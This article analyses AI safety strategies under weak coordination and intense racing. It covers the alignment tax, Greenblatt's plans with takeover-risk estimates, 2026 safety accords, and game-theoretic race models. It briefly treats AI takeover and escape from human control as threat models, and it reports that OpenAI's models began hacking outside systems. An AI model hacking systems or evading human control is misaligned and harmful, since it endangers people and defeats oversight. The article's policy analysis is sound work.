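# AI safety strategies for a world of weak coordination and intense racing

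## Why racing weakens safety, and what planning for weak coordination means

A small number of companies are trying to build AI systems that can do nearly all intellectual work better than people can. Some of the people building them expect great benefits but also think the systems could cause a catastrophe. Someone might use such a system to make a biological weapon. A system might also pursue goals nobody intended and become too capable for anyone to stop, which researchers call AI takeover. The field of AI safety tries to prevent outcomes like these.

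Many AI safety plans assume that the leading companies will slow down together, by agreement or by law, or that whichever company is ahead will at least use its lead carefully. Both assumptions may prove wrong. Under weak coordination, developers and governments cannot make or enforce shared limits on AI development. Planning for it means looking for ways to reduce the danger without such limits. These include research that makes safe systems cheaper to build and defences that one country can set up on its own.

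### The race problem

A race here is a contest to build more capable AI first. The winner gets most of the prize, which may be profit or military power, so each developer gains from speed.

A developer that spends three more months testing a new system before releasing it bears the losses from the delay alone. Customers and investors may leave for a rival, and if the prize for arriving first is large, three months could decide who gets it. The testing makes a catastrophe less likely, which benefits everyone, including the developer's rivals. Because the developer bears all the losses but gets only a small share of the benefit, it will tend to put less effort into safety than the rest of the world would like.

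A single developer with no competitors would have this problem too, just as a factory can pollute a river without competing with anyone, but racing makes it worse. When one developer pauses, a rival may release a comparable system in the meantime with less testing, so the pause improves safety less than it seems to. Racing also encourages more racing, because a company that thinks it is careful and its competitors are reckless has an argument for getting there first. Every developer could prefer that they all take the three months and still refuse to do so alone.

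This reasoning has a limit, because no prize would persuade the people who run AI companies to release a system they were certain would kill them along with everyone else. Competition can still push them to release a dangerous system when the risk is moderate or when they disagree about how big it is. If five companies hold five different estimates of the danger, the one with the lowest estimate sets the pace. In formal game theory models of such races, the results depend a good deal on how each developer responds to the others.

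In September 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The same day, the New York Times revealed that executives at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Yet OpenAI also announced that it would delay its stock market listing until it could make safety decisions with confidence, though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time. Racing developers do, then, make some sacrifices for safety. The strategies differ on how much developers will sacrifice and what would make them sacrifice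 more.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call that burden the alignment tax, which is the extra expense, delay or lost performance that comes from building an AI system safely instead of unsafely. An aligned system does what its developers intend, even when nobody is watching. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, includes developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance in the tax, as well as money.

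If the alignment tax is zero, an aligned system performs exactly as well as an unaligned one, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is total, aligning a system makes it useless, so a developer can only choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. The actual tax is presumably somewhere between these extremes.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between paying the tax and reducing it. To pay it, companies and governments would accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. This takes political will, meaning how much cost and delay the people in charge will accept to reduce risk. According to LessWrong's summary of Christiano's view, researchers can reduce the tax in two ways. They can advance the kinds of AI that are already easier to align, so that those kinds get ahead of the alternatives, or they can make the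 methods developers already use easier to align. For any method that might produce an unaligned system, the aim is an aligned version that costs so little extra that developers would choose to use it.

Coordination matters to both responses, but not equally. Suppose that careful testing delays a system by four months, and that the leading developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival. If a law imposes the delay on every developer, the leader still finishes two months ahead. If the leader does the same testing alone, it finishes two months behind. Companies that would accept a delay without much complaint under a rule that binds them all may therefore each refuse to accept it alone.

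This is the main reason people who expect coordination to stay poor are so interested in reducing the tax. If the delay in the example shrinks from four months to one, the leader can test without anyone else's agreement and still finish first. But this protects the world only from the leader's system, and the developer in second place still has to decide what to do about its own.

Some evidence suggests that developers leave feasible safety measures undone. SaferAI, which rates AI companies on risk management, gives its highest overall score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice already in use at any AI company would score 59%. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, cites these ratings and argues that willingness is in shorter supply than ideas. It also quotes Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher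 who used to believe that the problem needed some deep new insight. Shlegeris now thinks that about forty measures, none of them very hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite for.

At least one competitor has carried out each practice that makes up the gap between 35% and 59%, so technical impossibility can't explain the gap. Competition may explain part of it, but so may inattention or disorganisation, and the ratings assess risk management rather than risk itself. The remedy depends on the cause. A disorganised company might welcome a ready-made tool, while a company that fears losing its place needs one that takes almost no time or money to use.

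### Greenblatt's ladder of plans

Possible futures vary greatly in how much political will there is and how much time it provides for safety work. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts these futures into five levels of political will, each with a corresponding amount of time for safety work. Much of that time comes from a lead, which is how far ahead in time one developer is of its nearest rival.

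| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, while AI capability grows slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months of lead |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly doesn't share its concern | Less than in Plan C, and only limited computing power |
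| E | Almost nobody | Almost no dedicated effort |

The lower plans differ from Plan A in the kind of work they involve as well as in scale. With ten years, people can invest heavily in understanding AI systems before building much stronger ones. With a few months, the company in Plan C aims for what Greenblatt calls a handoff, turning the remaining safety work over to AI systems it trusts enough to do it. Greenblatt expects this to be fast and possibly "janky". In Plan D, the small team tries to get as much useful safety research from the AI systems as its computing budget allows, and to prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E, there is so little to work with that Greenblatt recommends trying to raise political will instead.

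Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* gives a figure of about 45% for Plan D, which it describes as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to get safety measures adopted.

Greenblatt has since become more pessimistic about Plan A. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that Greenblatt worked on and that depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029. Greenblatt then put the risk at about 19% under Plan A and still about 45% under Plan D. By these estimates, an international agreement with real enforcement cuts the risk by a bit more than half, compared with a cut of 84% in the earlier figures.

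These figures are one researcher's judgements, and nobody can check them. They also describe different worlds, so the gaps between them may not equal the reduction in risk from moving one world to a better plan. A world that managed to negotiate Plan A would probably be more sensible in other respects too, and some of the lower risk would come from that. If the 2025 figures are roughly right, takeover risk is 38 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan D, and 30 points lower under Plan D than under Plan E. Moving from E to D doesn't require a treaty, only a company that lets a few people do safety work and gives them some computing power. On this view, a large part of the avoidable risk lies between Plans E and D, and Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D.

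Plans C, D and E are all cases of weak coordination, and Plan A clearly is not. Plan B is harder to classify because a US government determined to secure a lead could impose a common rule on American developers, which would create coordination inside the country, but no agreement would bind anyone outside it. Internationally, Plan B is a unilateral measure, a step that one actor can take without agreement from any other.

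Plan C and Plan D differ in the leading company's attitude to safety, so weak coordination has a milder and a harsher form. Nobody can make a shared rule in either form, but in the milder one the leader is careful and has some months to spend on safety, while in the harsher one there is no careful leader. Intense racing can turn the milder form into the harsher one without anybody changing their mind, because a well-intentioned company with a two-week lead can't spend two to nine months on safety and still be first. A strategy that relies on a careful leader therefore also needs that leader to have a big enough lead to give some of it up.

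### Where coordination stands in late 2026

The second half of 2026 brought more public agreement about slowing down than any earlier period, and very little that binds anyone.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown itself, because they wrote that the world lacks both the technical and the governance tools for one. They gave the race as the reason for their request, writing that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to unilaterally slow the acceleration of AI development.

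The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Some of them have the authority to slow their own companies down, or at least a strong voice in the decision. When people in that position ask a government for a tool that works on everyone, it is fairly good evidence that they feel the pressure the letter describes. The request could also be an easy way to support restraint without practising it, and it is hard to tell from outside which explanation is right.

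In September, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all publicly agreed that AI development needs to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and pushback from President Donald Trump. Without waiting for others, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This unilateral measure is spreading by imitation, but it doesn't slow anyone down much. The bigger proposals in Amodei's plan, such as a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves, all need other parties to agree.

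Trump answered on September 29 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and see that problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu reported that Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

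If the companies carry out all four layers, they and their boards will know more about the companies' systems, which is worth having. But the accord leaves the race problem unchanged, because none of the layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and a company that quietly skips one will save money and face no penalty.

The public seems to want more than this. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, cited a September poll in which 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good and 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) appeared three days after the accord. Trump rejected the calls despite progress at a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping.

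The widest agreement of the year is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on November 9. That day, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies, and the declaration remained open to new endorsements. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom joining Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It listed nine companies and no longer included the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

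On paper, the Paris Call goes further than the White House Accord. Developers who signed it committed to disclosing known risks and to having mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories committed to sharing information about serious incidents. Some of the wording is loose. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves a reluctant company plenty of room to avoid it.

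The larger weakness is that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House Accord and the Paris Call, and no Chinese developer signed either. A developer in a race has most reason to refuse a limit that binds it but not its closest competitors, so it isn't surprising that the signatories did not agree to one.

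Coordination could improve. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* counts 40 members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI by mid-2026, a number that had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. But that was only 7% of Congress, and the author estimated that about three of them had reached the highest level of engagement on the essay's scale. Someone planning for AI safety at the end of 2026 can reasonably hope for working institutions, but would be unwise to count on them.

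### What dependence on coordination costs

If all the approaches to AI safety could fail for the same reason, having many of them doesn't ensure that one will work. An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared cause of failure matters.

Suppose there are five routes to safety, each with a 40% chance of success, and only one needs to succeed. If the routes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

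Now suppose that every route leans on institutions. When governments and agreements function, each route succeeds 70% of the time. When they don't, each succeeds 10% of the time. If the two cases are equally likely, each route still succeeds 40% of the time on average, so anybody who examined the routes one by one would notice no change. But the chance that all five fail is now:

½ × 0.3⁵ + ½ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.30

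The risk that all five routes fail together has risen from 8% to 30%, and nearly all of it comes from the case where institutions fail. All five fail 59% of the time when institutions fail, compared with about 0.25% of the time when institutions work.

Next, free one route from its dependence. It succeeds 40% of the time whatever institutions do, so it is no better on average than it was. The chance of total failure becomes:

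0.6 × (½ × 0.3⁴ + ½ × 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.20

Making one of the five routes independent cuts the risk by a third. Adding a sixth, dependent route only lowers it from 30% to about 27%.

The independent route could work much less than 40% of the time and still be worth choosing. Measures that one actor can take alone are often weaker than measures backed by law, but in this example, swapping a dependent route for an independent one breaks even when the independent one works just 11% of the time. A mediocre strategy that works in a badly run world can be worth as much as an impressive one that needs a well-run world, because the well-run world already has four other routes that could work.

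A 50% chance that institutions work is also rather optimistic, given the events of autumn 2026. If the chance is only 20%, and everything else about the dependent routes stays the same, all five routes fail 47% of the time. Making one of the dependent routes independent of institutions, with a 40% chance of success, lowers that to 32%.

The example is simplified. Real strategies can help or hinder each other, and a single success may not be enough. All the strategies could also fail together for reasons other than institutions. If aligning very capable systems turns out to be far harder than researchers hope, several strategies that need no agreement will fail along with the ones that do.

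Independence from coordination is also a matter of degree. A company that acts alone still needs enough of a lead to slow down for safety, a cheaper safety method still needs rivals to adopt it, and a national defence still needs a government able to fund and run it. The test of a strategy is therefore how much of its value would remain if no treaty were ever agreed and the leading company were rushing.

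## How competitors respond when safety gets cheaper or one of them slows down

How well a strategy works in a race depends partly on how competitors react to it. A company that gets a cheaper way to make its systems safe may build the system it had already planned, with less danger, or build a more dangerous one that it wouldn't have dared to build before. When one company slows down, its rivals may feel less hurried, or they may speed up to take its place. Nobody has measured these reactions among AI developers directly. Researchers rely mostly on mathematical models, and a little on an experiment in which people played rival technology companies.

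### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

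A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. If e is 0, the team is equally happy whoever succeeds, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain has shrunk to the size of the cost, which happens at

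s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en. With µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams face 80%. For two teams, lowering enmity to 0.75 reduces the risk to 33%, and lowering it to 0.5 reduces the risk to zero.

The parameter µ determines how much ability counts compared with cutting corners. Doubling it to 2 removes the danger for two teams even at full enmity, because skipping precautions then gains a team too little to justify the risk. Halving the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety has exactly the same effect on the formula, so a lower alignment tax always helps in this model. Armstrong and colleagues thought the best way to influence µ might be to direct research towards kinds of AI that reward risk-taking less.

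Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. For two teams with µ = 1 and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once each team learns its own capability, and it stays at 67% if they also learn each other's. A team has a reason to take more risks if it knows it is weak or sees a rival close behind.

Extra teams usually add danger, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If capability matters enough, this effect outweighs the extra competition. At µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, though the risk is already low with two teams.

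### Risk compensation

In that model, a team cannot change its capability, so it can only trade safety for a better chance of winning. Real developers also choose how powerful a system to build and how widely to release it, so they can respond to safety improvements by taking more risk. This is called risk compensation. In the best-known example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

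Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, works through a simple case with only one developer. People outside the company do an amount S of safety work. The company then chooses C, a combined measure of how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it, in terms of the benefit to the company. The company gets C unless the AI causes a catastrophe, in which case it gets nothing. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. More capability lowers this chance and more safety work raises it.

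The company wants to make C × e^(−C/S) as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives

e^(−C/S) × (1 − C/S) = 0, so C = S

The chance of survival is then e^(−1), or about 37%, whatever S is. If researchers double the amount of safety work, the company doubles C. It gets twice the benefit at the same risk, but nobody is safer, because the added capability offsets all of the added safety work.

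The calculation assumes that the company sees a world without AI as no better than a catastrophe. Most people would disagree, so Trammell adds a value k for life without AI. The company now maximises (C + k) × e^(−C/S), and its best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. When AI is so unsafe that S is below k, the company builds nothing dangerous and survival is certain. Once safety work raises S above k, the company starts building, and the chance of survival falls as S rises further.

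Both results depend on C being able to grow without limit. Suppose instead that the company can't usefully go beyond C = 10, however little it worries about safety. Applying Trammell's formulas to this case gives the following chances of survival:

| Safety work S | k = 0, no limit on C | k = 0, C at most 10 | k = 5, C at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| 10 | 37% | 37% | 61% |
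| 15 | 37% | 51% | 51% |
| 20 | 37% | 61% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 90% |

Once the company reaches the limit, it can no longer respond to further safety work by taking more risk, so survival improves. Before that, a company that values life without AI goes through a dangerous period when its systems are safe enough that it is tempted to use them but could still kill people. Trammell thinks aviation followed a similar path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

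In motor racing, unlike in air travel, going slightly faster can decide who wins. Trammell reports especially good evidence of strong risk compensation in the American stock car series NASCAR, and suggests that drivers there are further from the point where extra risk stops being worthwhile. In this respect, an AI race with a large prize for the winner looks more like NASCAR than like an airline.

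Researchers who measure the effects of making something safer usually find some improvement, so people probably don't normally offset the whole gain by taking more risk. One reason is that people take time to adjust. The risk is lower until a developer responds to a safety improvement with a more capable system. If the most dangerous period of AI development lasts only a year or two, a slow response might come too late to offset the gain.

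A commenter on Trammell's post objected that the theory only works if safety concerns are holding developers back a lot, and that they weren't. If developers are already going at full speed, better safety can't make them go faster. Trammell mostly agreed about 2024 but expected this to change once developers could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks. The theory would therefore matter more as systems become more frightening, because a new safety method could change the behaviour of a company that has begun to delay systems out of fear.

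Some safety work is less exposed to this problem. Trammell recommends making the moderately capable systems that developers will deploy anyway much safer, without doing the same for the more dangerous systems they are holding back. Tests that show a developer its system is riskier than it believed can also help, because they don't reduce the risk of adding capability, as a better safety method does.

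### The performance boundary

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled the same problem for competing companies. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, worked with Trager to turn the model into an interactive web app. A curve in the model shows the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough moves the curve, so a company can have the same performance with less risk, or more performance with the same risk. Competition pushes companies towards more performance, which in some cases uses up the breakthrough's whole safety benefit.

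Developers stop compensating for added safety at the performance boundary, the level of capability beyond which further gains are too costly to pursue, whatever the risk. The limit of 10 in the table is such a boundary. It explains why developers' responses may cancel out small improvements in safety but not large ones. With k = 0, doubling S from 5 to 10 leaves the chance of survival at 37%, while doubling it again to 20 raises the chance to 61%.

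Safety research helps most reliably when companies care least about safety. A reckless company already takes as much risk as it can, so any safety improvement it adopts makes its systems less dangerous. A fairly careful company has been limiting its risk, and may respond to a small improvement by taking more. Modeling Cooperation concludes that with companies like this, only the largest improvements are certain to reduce the overall risk.

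This is encouraging for the harsher form of weak coordination, in which no careful company leads. Developers in that world are probably near the boundary, so safety methods that require little money or effort should help as much as they appear to. The difficulty is getting a reckless company to use them at all, which depends on how much they require. In the milder form, where a careful leader has held back, such methods are easier to introduce, but their benefits are also easier to lose.

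The boundary can also move if a safety method helps developers build more capable systems, because even a reckless company can then respond by going further. Modeling Cooperation says the model ignores this, and expects the resulting compensation to be smaller than when companies are far from the boundary. In the model, better safety can also leave the world at greater risk than before. This result requires restrictive assumptions about how the safety improvement works and how companies win, and the group thinks it very unlikely in practice.

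### Gan's three racing companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the speed of a race and how that speed changes. It considers three companies in the period after AI can automate machine learning engineering and before it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. It uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

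Going more slowly gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later level. Going slowly also means people spend more months living with dangerous systems already in use, but with Gan's numbers the extra learning outweighs this, so delay lowers the total danger.

Gan calls the danger avoided by one more month of delay the value of a month, V. It measures cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. At racing speed V is 8.3%, and yet the companies don't slow down. Three forces keep them going:

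- Discounting. Companies prefer to be paid sooner, at a rate of 3% a year or 0.25% a month.
- The hazard externality. A catastrophe would ruin all three companies, but each one weighs only its own loss, which is a third of the total. This adds 0.5% a month.
- The contest. Arriving earlier than its rivals gives a company a better chance of winning the commercial prize. This adds 7.5% a month.

Together they make a hurdle of about 8.3%, and a racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month is worth at least that much:

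V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. Under a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once, the companies arrive together and none gains on the others. The contest and the hazard externality then drop out of the formula, and the hurdle falls to r, or 0.25%.

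Racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and reach the second milestone in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The best industry-wide rule cuts that share to 0.06%, nearly halting that research, which extends the time to the milestone to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. A rule that could delay the milestone by at most 12 months is easier to imagine, but it leaves the risk at 47%.

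In Gan's model, as in that of Armstrong and colleagues, more rivals mean more risk: 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that extra companies add no danger at a given speed. If each extra company does add danger, the companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

The results for cheaper safety and for restraint bear most directly on planning for weak coordination:

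| What changes | Share of computing power that racing or regulated companies spend on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 75% |
| Safety research becomes 1.25 times as productive | 61% | 66% |
| Safety research becomes twice as productive | 95% | 44% |
| Every company spends 25% of its computing power on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One company almost stops capability research | 35% (the other two) | 57% |
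| A common rule delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| The industry's best common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

When safety research becomes 1.25 times as productive, the risk falls from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if the companies kept to their old speed, but they race harder because waiting another month is now less valuable. Across the larger improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. This is risk compensation, but it is much weaker than in Trammell's simplest case, since most of the benefit remains.

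In this model, doubling the productivity of safety research without any coordination lowers the risk to 44%, slightly better than the 47% from a common rule with a 12-month limit. A large enough technical advance can therefore do as much as a fairly ambitious agreement in the model. But the comparison depends heavily on Gan's numbers, and nobody knows how to double the productivity of safety research.

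Raising the share of computing power each company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% would lower the risk to 53.6%. The companies again respond by speeding up, this time until safety and capability research use all their computing power and none remains for customers. No real company could do that for long. The companies in Gan's model do it because customer revenue isn't part of what they try to maximise, so the model probably overstates how far real companies would go. A 25% requirement would also need somebody to impose it, which makes it a poor example of safety without coordination.

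### When one company holds back

If one of Gan's three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that a rule holding all three to 0.06% would achieve. A milder cut to 10% by one company lowers the risk only to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do the same.

Most of the 18-point fall comes from the company that stops. In Gan's baseline, each of three equally fast companies creates a third of the danger. If the other two carried on as before, the risk would be about 61%, so their response accounts for around four points of the fall.

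Gan shows that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large compared with what companies keep whether they win or lose, and by speeding up if it is smaller. The baseline assumes a prize exactly at the threshold between the two, so even the direction of the response depends on an assumption that nobody has tested.

A company that stops racing gives up almost all chance of winning, and its rivals still have a more than 50% chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone. In the model, the company could increase its own payoff by racing again, so it wouldn't keep a voluntary promise to slow down unless it cared about something besides that payoff. If it did keep the promise, it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is a large reduction for a single company to achieve.

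### What Gan assumed

Almost all the numbers behind these results are assumptions or judgements rather than measurements. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040: Plan A*. So does the judgement that the risk would be 40% if the government capped each company's risk using outside assessments. Gan added other assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months and that the prize makes up half of what the industry stands to gain.

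Gan then chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause in the model would produce the 40% figure. If safety research were only three quarters as productive, racing companies would spend 95% of their computing power on capability research and the risk would reach 89%. If safety researchers learned nothing during the delay, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to.

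Gan set the strength of the contest in a similar way, choosing the value that would make racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. At that strength, a company with a year's lead over two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. Because the strength was chosen to produce that spending, the model can't be evidence that competition for the prize drives real companies. Gan acknowledges that the calibration largely determines the contest's share of the hurdle.

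The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest also depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the best common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%. The two forces multiply each other, because a company that counts only a third of the harm it causes responds three times as strongly to any reason for speed.

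Gan also ran the model with a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule lowers that risk to 3.8%, so the gap between racing and coordination is 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the earlier run. A month of delay at racing speed is worth 1.7%, down from 8.3%. The contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average, and the hazard externality for more than half. Lowering the commercial stakes would help less here than in the earlier run, and holding companies responsible for the harm they cause would help more.

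If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value for the strength of the contest produces the level of racing Gan assumed, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would make companies race harder than that. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan mentions give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although these are for AI risk in general and the model's figure is for a race at full speed. Companies that believe such estimates may hurry even with very little competitive pressure.

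The model also cannot reproduce the assumed racing share, at any strength of contest, if the time between the milestones at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. At the baseline strength, the companies in that case race as fast as they can. Gan's calculations for cheaper safety and for one company's restraint use the 75% case and the 18-month period, so they show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

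### Open publication and the White House Accord

Surprisingly, Gan finds that the race would slow as much as under a common rule if every company published its capability discoveries immediately. The companies would all work from the same knowledge and finish at the same time, so none could win by hurrying. Each company's research would also speed up everyone else's, so each would be responsible for danger across the whole industry. The contest and the hazard externality would both disappear, and average spending on capability research would fall to 0.06%, the same as under the common rule.

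Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are, which seems to conflict with Gan's result. But their teams can see each other's capability without being able to share it, so one team is still ahead and can still win, whereas in Gan's version publication removes the lead.

Gan lists several ways real publication would fall short of this. A delay before release gives the discoverer a head start, and research that a company keeps private restores the reason to race. Published discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Gan interprets the danger as AI systems escaping human control, so the result doesn't cover misuse of published research by criminals or terrorists. A company that publishes alone helps its competitors and gets nothing back, so open publication needs much the same coordination as the common rule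 it might replace.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord and its voluntary audits. Since these don't limit speed, the companies race as hard as before. The audits could still lower the risk by leading companies to do more or better safety research. But even if every company responded by spending 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk would be 53.6%. Making the accord's controls compulsory would not change this, since each company could still choose its own speed. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work, so the calculation leaves out the chance that they catch a dangerous system.

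### People playing the race

All these models assume that developers calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online, and each played a company competing for technological supremacy.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points each round. Two safe players got 1 point each and two unsafe players got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

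The winner then faced a risk of losing everything earned in the game. This risk rose with the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

Of 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and the main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The data supported none of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe in about 56% of decisions in both groups. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices in the race either. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so the size of the risk seems to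 have had some effect.

The researchers found little of what they were looking for, so they explored the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's previous choice. In the simplest regression that included the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect appears in all the main regressions that tested it, but it is smaller in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, where it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

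The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly when both players had been safe in the previous round. That result is statistically significant when the regression accounts for each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from habit, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

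These results don't show that one player's unsafe move caused the other's, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game. The researchers describe the results as associations, and even their most complete regression explains little of the variation in players' choices.

This game differs considerably from the situation of an AI company. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of at most £5, and nobody lost money they had brought with them. A company has billions of dollars at stake and months to debate a decision with its lawyers and board. The game also left out the main reason for worrying about AI races. An unsafe winner could ruin only its own earnings, so the game can't test how people behave when their risks threaten everyone. Nor can its percentages be used to estimate how often a company would cut corners.

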